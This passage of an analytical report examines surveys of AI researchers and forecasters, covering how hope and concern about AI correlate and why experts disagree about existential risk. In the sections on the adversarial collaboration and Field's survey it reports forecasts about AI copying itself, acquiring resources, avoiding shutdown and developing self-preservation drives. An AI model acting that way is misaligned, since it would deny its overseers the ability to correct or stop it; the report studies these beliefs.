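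Because each person's answers total 100%, at least one of the four correlations with "extremely good" must be negative, although arithmetic alone doesn't determine which. A correlation is a rescaled covariance, which measures whether people who are above average on one answer tend to be above average on another. The fixed total makes the covariances of one answer with all the others add up to minus that answer's variance, a measure of how much people differ on it.

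One way to find a neutral point is to imagine respondents whose answers have no connection except the total. Each of them pours a random amount of sand into each of five boxes, without looking at the other four, and then converts the amounts to percentages. If the amounts follow a certain standard pattern (gamma distributions with a common scale), the percentages follow what statisticians call a Dirichlet distribution. The correlation between two boxes then depends only on their average percentages, *a* and *b*:

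correlation = −√[ *ab* / ((1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)) ]

With the 2023 averages of 23% for extremely good and 9% for extremely bad, this gives a correlation of −0.17. Finding that correlation in the real answers would therefore be no evidence that hopeful people worry less. A correlation of zero would suggest that hope and concern tend slightly to go together, but that the fixed total had hidden this.

The neutral point also changes when the averages change. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), the averages in 2022 were 24% and 14%, which put the neutral point at −0.23. The correlation could therefore rise from −0.23 to −0.17 between the two surveys without any interesting change in researchers' attitudes.

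Real answers don't follow a Dirichlet distribution exactly. People give round numbers and many zeros, and their opinions about mildly bad and extremely bad outcomes are probably connected. So −0.17 is only a rough estimate of how the fixed total affects the correlation.

An analyst can remove most of the problem by replacing the raw figure for extremely bad outcomes with its share of what a respondent had left after answering "extremely good". Someone who gives 40% to the good extreme and 6% to the bad one has given the bad one a tenth of the remaining 60%. Someone who gives 10% and 9% has also given the bad one a tenth of the remaining 90%. The second person looks more worried in the raw data only because the first had fewer points left. For the sand-pouring respondents, the adjusted figure is unrelated to hope, so a correlation of zero is again the neutral point.

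Statisticians often analyse percentages by taking logarithms of ratios. They might compare the ratio of extremely good to extremely bad with the ratio of both extremes to the middle. Rescaling the answers doesn't change these ratios, which is an advantage. But a ratio with a zero in it has no usable logarithm, and 36% of respondents gave zero to at least one extreme. The analyst would have to replace each zero with a small number, and the results depend heavily on which number they choose. A respondent who gave 10% to extremely good and 0% to extremely bad favours the good extreme by 10 to 1 if the zero becomes 1%, and by 1,000 to 1 if it becomes 0.01%.

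Log-ratios can also create a correlation. If an analyst divides the probabilities of extremely good and extremely bad outcomes by the same middle probability, a respondent who gives the middle little probability will have two high ratios, and one who gives it a lot will have two low ones. Hope and concern would then appear to rise together even if they were unrelated.

Some evidence suggests that the fixed total affects researchers' answers about extinction. The average probability for the extremely bad outcome was 9%. On the separate extinction questions, which had no fixed total, Grace and colleagues report averages of 16%, 19% and 14%, depending on the wording. The medians were much closer, so most of the difference must come from people with high estimates. A fixed total should affect these people most, because a researcher who writes 60% for extinction has only 40% left for all other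 outcomes.

Other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. The separate questions explicitly include disempowerment and ask about AI advances in general rather than high-level machine intelligence. But if the fixed total does hold down high estimates of extinction, it also distorts the correlation.

### Disagreement about magnitude and about direction

The sign of the correlation depends on what people disagree about. Let the magnitude *m* be the total probability a person assigns to the two extremes, and let the direction *v* be the share of that total assigned to the good one. The person's probability of an extremely good outcome is then *m* × *v*, and their probability of an extremely bad one is *m* × (1 − *v*). Emma and Felix disagreed only about whether powerful AI would arrive, so they differed only in *m*. Emma and Hugo differed mainly in *v* because they disagreed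 about whether it would be safe.

Suppose that *m* and *v* are independent across people, so that knowing how much weight someone gives to the extremes tells you nothing about how she divides it. The covariance of hope and concern is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Writing *m̄* and *v̄* for the averages of *m* and *v*, and "var" for variance, the two parts are:

average of the product = mean(*m*²) × [*v̄*(1 − *v̄*) − var(*v*)]

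product of the averages = *m̄*² × *v̄*(1 − *v̄*)

Since mean(*m*²) equals *m̄*² plus var(*m*), subtracting the second line from the first leaves:

covariance = var(*m*) × *v̄*(1 − *v̄*) − var(*v*) × mean(*m*²)

More disagreement about magnitude increases the first term, which raises the correlation, while more disagreement about direction increases the second term, which lowers the correlation.

In the 2023 survey, respondents gave the two extremes a combined 32% on average, with about 72% of that going to the good one. The table shows two invented groups with these averages. In group 1, the total for the extremes is either 52% or 12%, and the good share is either 82% or 62%. In group 2, the totals are closer together, at 42% or 22%, and the good shares are further apart, at 97% or 47%.

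| Respondent | Group 1: extremely good | Group 1: extremely bad | Group 2: extremely good | Group 2: extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olga | 42.6% | 9.4% | 40.7% | 1.3% |
| Paul | 32.2% | 19.8% | 19.7% | 22.3% |
| Rita | 9.8% | 2.2% | 21.3% | 0.7% |
| Simon | 7.4% | 4.6% | 10.3% | 11.7% |

For group 1, the formula gives 0.04 × 0.2016 − 0.01 × 0.1424, or about +0.0066. Dividing by the spread of each answer gives a correlation of +0.66. For group 2, the formula gives 0.01 × 0.2016 − 0.0625 × 0.1124, or about −0.0050, and the correlation is −0.51.

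The groups have the same average hope and average concern. In each group, everyone gives some probability to both extremes, and two out of four people give at least 5% to both. Readers could not reliably tell the groups apart using the kind of figures that AI Impacts announced in January 2024.

The two kinds of disagreement are easier to compare on similar scales. Disagreement about magnitude is var(*m*) divided by mean(*m*²). It is zero when everyone gives the extremes the same total. When the average total is 32%, it can be at most 68%, which happens when some people give the extremes 100% and the rest give them zero. Disagreement about direction is var(*v*) divided by *v̄*(1 − *v̄*). It ranges from zero to 100%, and reaches 100% when each person puts their whole total on one side. The covariance is positive when the magnitude figure is larger than the direction figure. The magnitude and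 direction figures are 28% and 5% in group 1, and 9% and 31% in group 2.

The sand-pouring respondents also fit this scheme, since their magnitude and direction are independent. Their disagreement about magnitude is always 68% of their disagreement about direction, so the correlation between their hopes and concerns is slightly below zero.

If researchers' totals for the extremes typically differ from the average by about 20 percentage points, as in group 1, the correlation is positive unless their good shares typically differ from the average by more than about 24 points. That is a lot of disagreement about direction, but AI researchers may well have it. In a group that includes people who think like LeCun and people who think like Yudkowsky, the first have good shares close to 100% and the second have good shares close to zero.

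The formula fails if magnitude and direction are connected. People who are sure that AI will transform the world may also be unusually gloomy about how, perhaps because the most detailed arguments for transformation come from writers who fear it. Concern would then rise with magnitude faster than hope does. Hope could instead rise faster if enthusiasm for the technology makes people expect large, good effects. With the individual answers, an analyst could calculate the covariance directly and use *m* and *v* only to explain it.

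### Differences between groups of researchers

Women gave less probability than men to both the good and bad extremes, which raises the overall correlation, but only slightly, because only about a tenth of the researchers were women. If women gave 8 points less than men to the good extreme and 4 points less to the bad one, this would add only about 0.03 to the correlation in a group as varied as group 1. Most other characteristics that Grace and colleagues checked had no statistically significant link with the answers about outcomes.

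The medians still show some differences that bear on the question:

| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in Asia | 15% | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| First degree in North America | 10% | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| Works in industry | 12.75% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Works in academia | 10% | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| Had thought more about AI's social impacts | 15% | 25% | 15% | 5% |
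| Had thought less | 10% | 30% | 12% | 5% |

Hope varies between these groups, but the median for the extremely bad outcome is 5% in all of them. This is only weak evidence that the groups are equally worried, because groups with modestly different views can have the same round-number median.

On the separate extinction questions, which are more informative, researchers with a first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America. They also expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years sooner than everyone else. This fits the argument from capability, on which the group that expects more from AI should have both higher hopes and graver concerns.

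On the five-outcome question, however, researchers educated in Asia seem to lean towards hope. They gave more points than their North American colleagues to both good outcomes and fewer to the mildly bad one. This may be partly because the total was fixed, so points given to flourishing could not also go to disaster. It's also possible that "severe disempowerment", which only the separate questions mention, worries them more than extinction does.

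People who had thought a lot about AI's social impacts also had both higher hopes and greater concern about extinction. On the five-outcome question, their medians were higher for "extremely good" and lower for "on balance good". Thinking about the subject seems to go with expecting larger effects, although it is unclear which causes the other.

These comparisons suggest that groups with higher hopes also tend to have greater concerns, but as with the Chinese and German participants, the link within each group may be different. Grace and colleagues report a figure for concern among senior researchers but no matching figure for hope. Of respondents who had spent 20 or more years in their current field, 48% gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents.

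### A table that conflicts with the other results

One table in both versions of the paper seems to show a strong negative link. It gives the share of respondents who put more than 10% probability on each extreme, broken down by how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

| Gave more than 10% to | Had thought little (621 people) | Had thought a lot (1,113 people) |
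|---|---|---|
| The extremely good outcome | 68% | 41% |
| The extremely bad outcome | 34% | 71% |

Taken at face value, this would be some of the best evidence in the survey that higher hopes go with lower concern, because people who had thought more would be much less hopeful and twice as likely to be seriously worried.

But if the medians are right, the table must be wrong. People who had thought a lot gave the extremely good outcome a median of 15%, so at least half of them must have given it more than 10%, but the table lists 41%. Their median for the extremely bad outcome was 5%, so no more than half can have given it more than 10%, but the table lists 71%. Swapping the two columns would fix the row for people who had thought a lot, but not the row for people who had thought little, whose median for the extremely bad outcome was also 5%.

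The table also conflicts with the result for the whole sample. By its figures, about 211 people who had thought little about the subject and 790 who had thought a lot, or about 1,001 in total, gave the extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. In the whole sample of 2,704, 38% of respondents, or about 1,028 people, gave it at least a 10% chance. That leaves fewer than 30 such people among the remaining 970 or so respondents, most of whom presumably said they had thought about the subject a moderate amount. About 3% of this middle group would then have been this worried, compared with 34% of those who had thought little and 71% of those who had thought a lot.

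The peer-reviewed version repeats the preprint's table and reports in its discussion that people who had thought more gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Answers to the separate extinction questions support that claim independently of the table. They don't support the table's other result, that people who had thought more had lower hopes, and the medians point the other way. The table isn't reliable evidence about the correlation until someone recalculates it from the individual answers.

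### Changes between survey years

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the medians for 2016. The 2019 figures come from a separate survey in which 373 researchers answered almost the same question (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022).

| Year | Extremely good: median | Extremely bad: median | Extremely good: mean | Extremely bad: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
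| 2016 | 20% | 5% | not given | not given |
| 2019 | 20% | 2% | not given | 7% |
| 2022 | 10% | 5% | 24% | 14% |
| 2023 | 10% | 5% | 23% | 9% |

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers became less hopeful about AI, and serious concern became more common. AI Impacts found that the share who thought an extremely bad outcome was at least as likely as not rose from 3% to 9%.

From 2022 to 2023, the averages for the extremely good and extremely bad outcomes both fell, reducing their total magnitude from 38% to 32%. Nearly all of the drop came from the extremely bad outcome, so the direction changed too, with the good share of the total rising from 63% to 72%.

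Even the fall in concern is uncertain, because it appeared on only one question. On the question about AI causing extinction or disempowerment, the average barely changed, from 15.7% in 2022 to 16.2% in 2023. On the question about losing control of AI, it went from 20.5% to 19.4%. Only 149 and 162 people answered these two questions in 2022, so a change of three points could easily have been missed. Still, the lack of a clear fall on either is a reason not to conclude much from the fall on the other question.

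We can learn little about individuals from trends in the averages. Bad news about AI safety could make every researcher less hopeful and more worried, as in the years up to 2022, without changing who was the most hopeful or the most worried. If the most hopeful researchers were also the most worried before the news, they could still be both afterwards.

Following the same researchers over time would be better. Zhang and colleagues came close when they wrote again to all 352 people who had answered in 2016, of whom 84 replied. But they combined these people's answers about outcomes with those of new respondents, so their results don't show whether those who had become more hopeful since 2016 had also become more or less concerned.

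### Other surveys of researchers

In the 2019 survey, about 11% of respondents assigned all their probability to the two good outcomes and none to neutral or bad ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these people may be overconfident. This group should lower the correlation between high hopes and dire concerns, since its members had no dire concerns, though some may have had only moderate hopes because they put most of their probability on "on balance good".

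Zhang and colleagues also checked whether researchers who expected better outcomes from human-level machine intelligence expected it to arrive sooner or later. They scored the five outcomes from +2 for extremely good to −2 for extremely bad and calculated each person's average score. A score one point higher went with an expected arrival time about 3% shorter, but the uncertainty ranged from about 24% shorter to 24% longer.

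The score is the wrong measure for testing the argument from capability, although this result seems to count against it. The score subtracts the probability of the bad extreme from the probability of the good one. The extremes therefore contribute the same amount for a researcher who gives 10% to the good extreme and 5% to the bad one as for a researcher who gives 30% and 25%, even though the second thinks an extreme outcome is much more likely. A fair test would be to add the two probabilities and check whether people with high totals expect the machines sooner.

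In 2022, Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in language processing, the branch of AI that produced today's chatbots, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* According to Grace and colleagues, 36% of the 327 participants agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Serious concern is therefore not limited to the conferences AI Impacts samples. But "plausible" has no fixed probability, so someone who thinks the chance is 1% could agree.

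The language-processing survey also included a statement about revolutionary change from AI. Counting how many people agreed with both statements would test whether they expect AI to have large effects, since a person who expects nothing dramatic should reject both. It would not test whether they are hopeful, because someone who expects AI to put most people out of work might agree that it will bring revolutionary change and dread it.

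In 2023, the Generation Lab, a polling firm, surveyed 216 computer science professors using a single scale from optimism to pessimism. Grace and colleagues report that 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI would end up and 17% were somewhat or extremely pessimistic. The optimistic share is close to the 68% of net optimists in the AI Impacts survey. Like Pew's question about excitement and concern, a single scale shows which way respondents lean but not how strong their hopes and concerns each are.

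### What the individual answers could show

AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers to its 2023 survey, so the correlation between respondents' hopes and concerns can be calculated. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed these data, but to study forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones. AI Impacts announced that work in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and invited others to use the open-source code for their own analyses.

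With 2,704 answers, the 95% margin of error for a correlation near zero would be about ±0.04, small enough to distinguish zero from −0.17 easily. A clearly positive correlation would mean that researchers disagree mainly about how much AI will change the world. A correlation well below −0.17 would mean that they disagree mainly about whether the change will be good, either because they have different views about control and misuse or because some are generally more hopeful and others more concerned.

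The choice of correlation coefficient may matter more than sampling error. An ordinary correlation gives great weight to people with unusual answers, and a few people account for much of the concern in this survey. Grace and colleagues report that one respondent in ten gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 25%, so this tenth must account for more than a quarter of the 9% average. People who put most of their probability on disaster have little left for flourishing, so they could make the ordinary correlation negative even if hope and concern rose together among everyone else. A rank correlation would be less sensitive to them because it uses only the order of people's answers.

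An analyst should also repeat the calculation without the respondents who gave zero to either extreme. If a positive correlation disappeared, it could be because some respondents avoid writing zero and others don't. If it remained among the 64% who gave some probability to both extremes, it would be much better evidence that the researchers with the highest hopes for AI also have the most serious concerns.

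## What experts who disagree about AI risk disagree about

The reasons experts give for disagreeing about AI risk also help show whether they differ mainly over how large AI's effects will be or over whether those effects will be good or bad. Disagreement about size makes hope and concern rise together across experts, while disagreement about direction makes one fall as the other rises. Values are a separate source of disagreement, since two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to build the technology.

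### Eight weeks of argument

In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The two groups often agreed about short-term developments in AI. Neither persuaded the other about extinction, although the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a project in which people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, most of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

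For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, made forecasts and argued online. In regular video calls, each had to summarise the views of someone from the other side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

They estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse so deep that the population stayed below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the full account of the project, give these results:

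| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

After two months, the most worried sceptic was still less worried than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything a sceptic had said. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why views changed so little, since both groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

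The strict definition accounts for part of the gap. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median estimate was 1% among the sceptics and 32% among the concerned. That is a 32-fold difference, down from more than 160-fold under the strict definition.

The institute chose people who strongly disagreed, so the size of the gap between them doesn't show how far apart AI researchers in general are. The concerned participants also came largely from one social network. The project is more useful for understanding why the participants disagreed.

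### Power and timing

Both groups expected powerful AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave an 88% chance. Emma and Felix, by contrast, disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive at all.

They disagreed about what would happen next. The institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

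The sceptics thought a few important tasks would still need humans long after AI had mastered the rest, as happened with self-driving cars. They also expected robots to lag behind software. They gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, while the concerned group gave this a 4% chance. Much of this resembles the case for AI as normal technology.

The concerned group also thought very rapid economic growth was far more likely than the sceptics did. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median sceptic gave 2%, and every sceptic's estimate was below the lowest in the concerned group. Growth is a poor measure of flourishing, but of the project's main forecasts, this one came closest to measuring benefits.

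The comparison fits the argument from capability, although the link within each group may be different.

Much of the disagreement about harm disappeared when the question covered a longer period. At a participant's suggestion, the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: AI causing extinction, halving the population, or lowering average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

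| When one of these outcomes happens | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

The last row may not equal the sum of the others, because each figure is a separate median. The sceptics spread their concern over centuries, while the concerned group expected the danger to come early.

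For the wider set of outcomes, the concerned group's estimate for the years before 2100 was less than five times the sceptical group's. But the gap between them was 27 percentage points, larger than the 20 points for existential catastrophe. The estimates were close in both ratio and percentage points only when the period was extended to a thousand years.

Many of the sceptics were therefore worried about AI, and some objected to being called sceptics. The median sceptic was more worried than the median concerned participant about one outcome, giving a 4% rather than a 2% chance that people's misuse of AI would cause a large fall in human well-being by 2100.

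As in Todd's comparison, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated how fast AI would progress. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to advances in AI that later happened, while the experts gave 24.6%. But the sceptics' argument about the centuries after powerful AI arrives concerns robots, institutions and human responses, so quick progress on tests is only indirect evidence about it.

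### What would change their minds

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. Most concerned events before 2030, so that they could be answered soon. The organisers turned the best ideas into forecasting questions and asked how each answer would change a participant's estimate.

The question whose answer would most narrow the disagreement between the groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Two participants, whom the organisers call Blake and Yael, illustrate how much the answer would help. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9%.

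If testers found these abilities, the gap between Yael and Blake would grow to about 30 percentage points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly change. If testers didn't find them, the gap would shrink to about 19 points. The expected gap is about 21.5 points, down from 22.7, when each case is weighted by how likely the pair thought it was. The best short-term question would therefore remove only about 5% of their disagreement on average, mostly because Yael would be reassured if testers didn't find the abilities.

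General progress in AI would do even less to narrow the disagreement. Forecasts made in 2023 implied that learning whether AI would solve new mathematical problems would push a typical pair of disagreeing experts slightly further apart. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics.

The sceptics' answers also show that the two groups disagreed about more than speed. If testers found by 2030 that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. If AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by then, the estimate would rise to 1.3%. These are big increases, but both estimates are still far below the concerned group's initial 25%. The sceptics thought society would respond well to early signs of harm.

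The concerned group cared most about the problem of aligning AI with what people want. If most careful experts agreed on a theoretical solution by 2030, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%. The median sceptic, who thought such a solution just as unlikely, would not change their estimate.

This stemmed from a disagreement about what goals an advanced AI would have. Concerned participants relied on the argument Amodei disputes, that gaining power helps with nearly every goal. Sceptics replied that very few possible goals require anyone's death, that violence and deception have serious drawbacks, and that AI trained on human material would probably pick up human values.

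A participant called Teshi noticed that the two groups also calculated the risk differently. Sceptics listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities. Concerned participants listed the things that must go right for humanity to survive and multiplied those. With five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the first method puts the chance of extinction at about 3% and the second puts it at about 97%. Each method depends on a prior view of what happens if nobody does anything special, though neither is wrong in itself.

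### Tools and agents

The same disagreement about control appears among researchers who were not selected for their opinions on risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, most of them academics. About 10% of the 1,090 people invited took part. Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the survey, "AGI" meant AI that is better at science, technology and mathematics than the best human scientists.

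| Statement | Everyone | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 2.98 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 2.54 | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 3.06 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.76 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.39 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
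| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 3.13 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who thought of AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that it would have no goals of its own, that we could turn it off and that the risks were overstated. People who thought of it as an uncontrollable agent tended to believe that it would protect itself and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

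The clusters are groups of beliefs, so they don't prove that researchers fall into two camps. Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant, and with a correlation of 0.25, many respondents could still hold mixed views. In the survey, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

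The group averages are fragile too. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that the averages come from only seven people. Most of them came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, where Field did the research.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature on AI safety. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", which covers ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those who didn't. But worry may have led people to the literature, just as it may have led some AI Impacts respondents to think more about the subject. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that power helps with nearly every goal, was only weakly correlated with thinking the risks overstated (−0.23). Field also gave respondents one of four short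 articles to read, and none clearly changed their opinions.

Field didn't ask what benefits respondents expected. The nearest question was when people should build AGI. Those who wanted AGI soon gave the statement that we can always turn AI off an average rating of 3.4, while those who never wanted AGI gave the statement 1.8. The answers about timing don't distinguish hope from a lack of concern, since someone may want AGI soon because she expects great benefits or because she sees little danger.

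### Whether values divide them

If experts had different values, evidence about AI would not settle their disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for such differences in the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests have included many AI researchers and executives. They used several language models to extract each guest's arguments and sort the premises into facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values.

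They then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, for 9,182 pairs. The models identified the points where the two arguments in each pair conflicted. Settling one conflict would sometimes resolve others, so the table counts only conflicts that don't depend on another. It also gives each type's share of all premises, which would also be its share of conflicts if every type of premise caused conflict equally often.

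| Type of premise | Existential risk: conflicts | Existential risk: premises | Jobs: conflicts | Jobs: premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

Values accounted for a smaller share of the conflicts than of the premises. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether anyone could recover from a serious failure.

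Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where they caused about a third of the conflicts. Some guests disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine could be as good as one with a person, which measuring loneliness would not settle. But there were so few arguments on this subject that the higher-than-expected share could be due to chance.

Speakers often leave their values unstated, so a study of transcripts could miss them. Koçak and colleagues had the models fill in missing premises, and 42.5% of the value premises in the data had not been said aloud. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but this check covered only the extraction, not the models' later judgements about where two arguments conflicted. Podcast guests also choose arguments to suit an audience, and those arguments may not be the reasons they hold their views.

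Koçak and colleagues note that the adversarial collaboration also found little moral conflict. This finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because the participants were estimating probabilities, and a person's values should not affect how likely she thinks extinction is. Still, the sceptics' comments support the finding. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% or a 25% chance that most of humanity would die.

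The podcast arguments also show that people can be optimistic about existential risk for quite different reasons. Ten speakers argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Other arguments relied on the claim that AI, because people design it, lacks the drives that evolution gave animals. A listener persuaded by the first reason would have little to hope for from superintelligence soon, but one persuaded by the second could still have very high hopes.

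Koçak and colleagues had to discard 40 pairs of arguments about existential risk because the same guest had made both the optimistic and the pessimistic argument, sometimes in different episodes.

### Benefits and harms of faster progress

None of these studies measured hopes and concerns equally well. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closer. Since June 2025, the institute has repeatedly asked more than 300 experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public, for forecasts about AI. In 2026, it asked about harms in one round and benefits in the next.

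Respondents in both rounds forecast what would happen if AI progressed slowly or rapidly up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it equals or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The harms in this table come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and the benefits from *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, both by the Forecasting Research Institute.

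| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity within five years | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The typical expert thus believes that more powerful AI would bring both more good and more harm, which is the central premise of the argument from capability. The table doesn't show whether experts with higher hopes also have greater concerns. The institute could find out by matching each expert's answers from the two rounds.

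The hopes are also more limited than the word "flourishing" suggests. The world's average life satisfaction was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most groups of forecasters expected it to reach only 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI progressed. Even with rapid progress, the median expert expected rich economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050. That is more than double the recent rate, but far below the 15% global growth that many concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration took seriously.

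Differences between experts and the public again suggest that hope and concern can rise together. In the panel's early rounds, experts usually expected more progress than the public. They later gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with the public's 35%. They also expected rapid progress to prevent more deaths from disease than the public expected. In Brauner and colleagues' German study, by contrast, experts saw less risk than the public, but participants rated each development's risk to them personally.

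In the first round, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched reality. The average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. The institute first reported these averages as the probabilities of the scenarios, although respondents had been asked to predict the panel's choices.

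A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't give her probability of winning the election. The institute had corrected its report by 2 December 2025 to state that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

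Another criticism in the post was that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress, which could have led respondents to expect more than they otherwise would. One of the report's authors replied that respondents only had to pick the best match, and that some thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. In mathematics, AI has now gone well beyond that scenario, in which it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. But the scenario could still have affected the answers people gave in 2025.

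The forecasts in the table don't depend on the corrected figures, because respondents assumed one scenario or the other. But the 23% isn't a probability, so we can't multiply it by the 10% chance of catastrophe to estimate the risk from rapid progress, the way we multiplied Emma's chances.

The experts broadly agreed that faster progress would raise the risk of catastrophe by leaving society less time to adapt. The 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration had been much more divided about growth above 15%. Ten thought it would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference.

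Two concerned participants show why. Vincent put the risk of existential catastrophe at 60% if such growth happened and about 14% if it didn't, because an economy growing that fast would contain very powerful AI. Stella put it at 1% with the growth and about 20% without it. The question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so to her, such growth would show that people had learned to control powerful systems.

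### Magnitude, direction and deadlines

The experts in these studies disagree about both the magnitude of AI's effects and their direction, meaning whether they will be good or bad. How much AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much it will change the world are questions of magnitude. Which goals it will develop, whether people can turn it off and how well society will respond are mainly questions of direction.

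One of the sceptics' arguments doesn't fit neatly into either description. They thought that even a hostile AI would find it hard to kill every human, including those in remote places. Someone who accepts this should consider extinction less likely and lesser disasters more likely, which lowers her concern but gives her no reason for higher hopes.

Disagreement about timing becomes disagreement about the size of AI's effects only when a question has a deadline. A sceptic who expects AI to dominate the world in 2450 will give low probabilities to both wonderful and terrible results by 2100. But AI Impacts asked about the long-run effects of machines that respondents had to assume would exist. The same sceptic could answer that question much more like a concerned participant, as the sceptics did when the institute asked about a thousand years. More of the remaining disagreement would then be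 about whether the effects will be good or bad, and the correlation between hope and concern would be lower than the contrast between the two groups' growth forecasts suggests.

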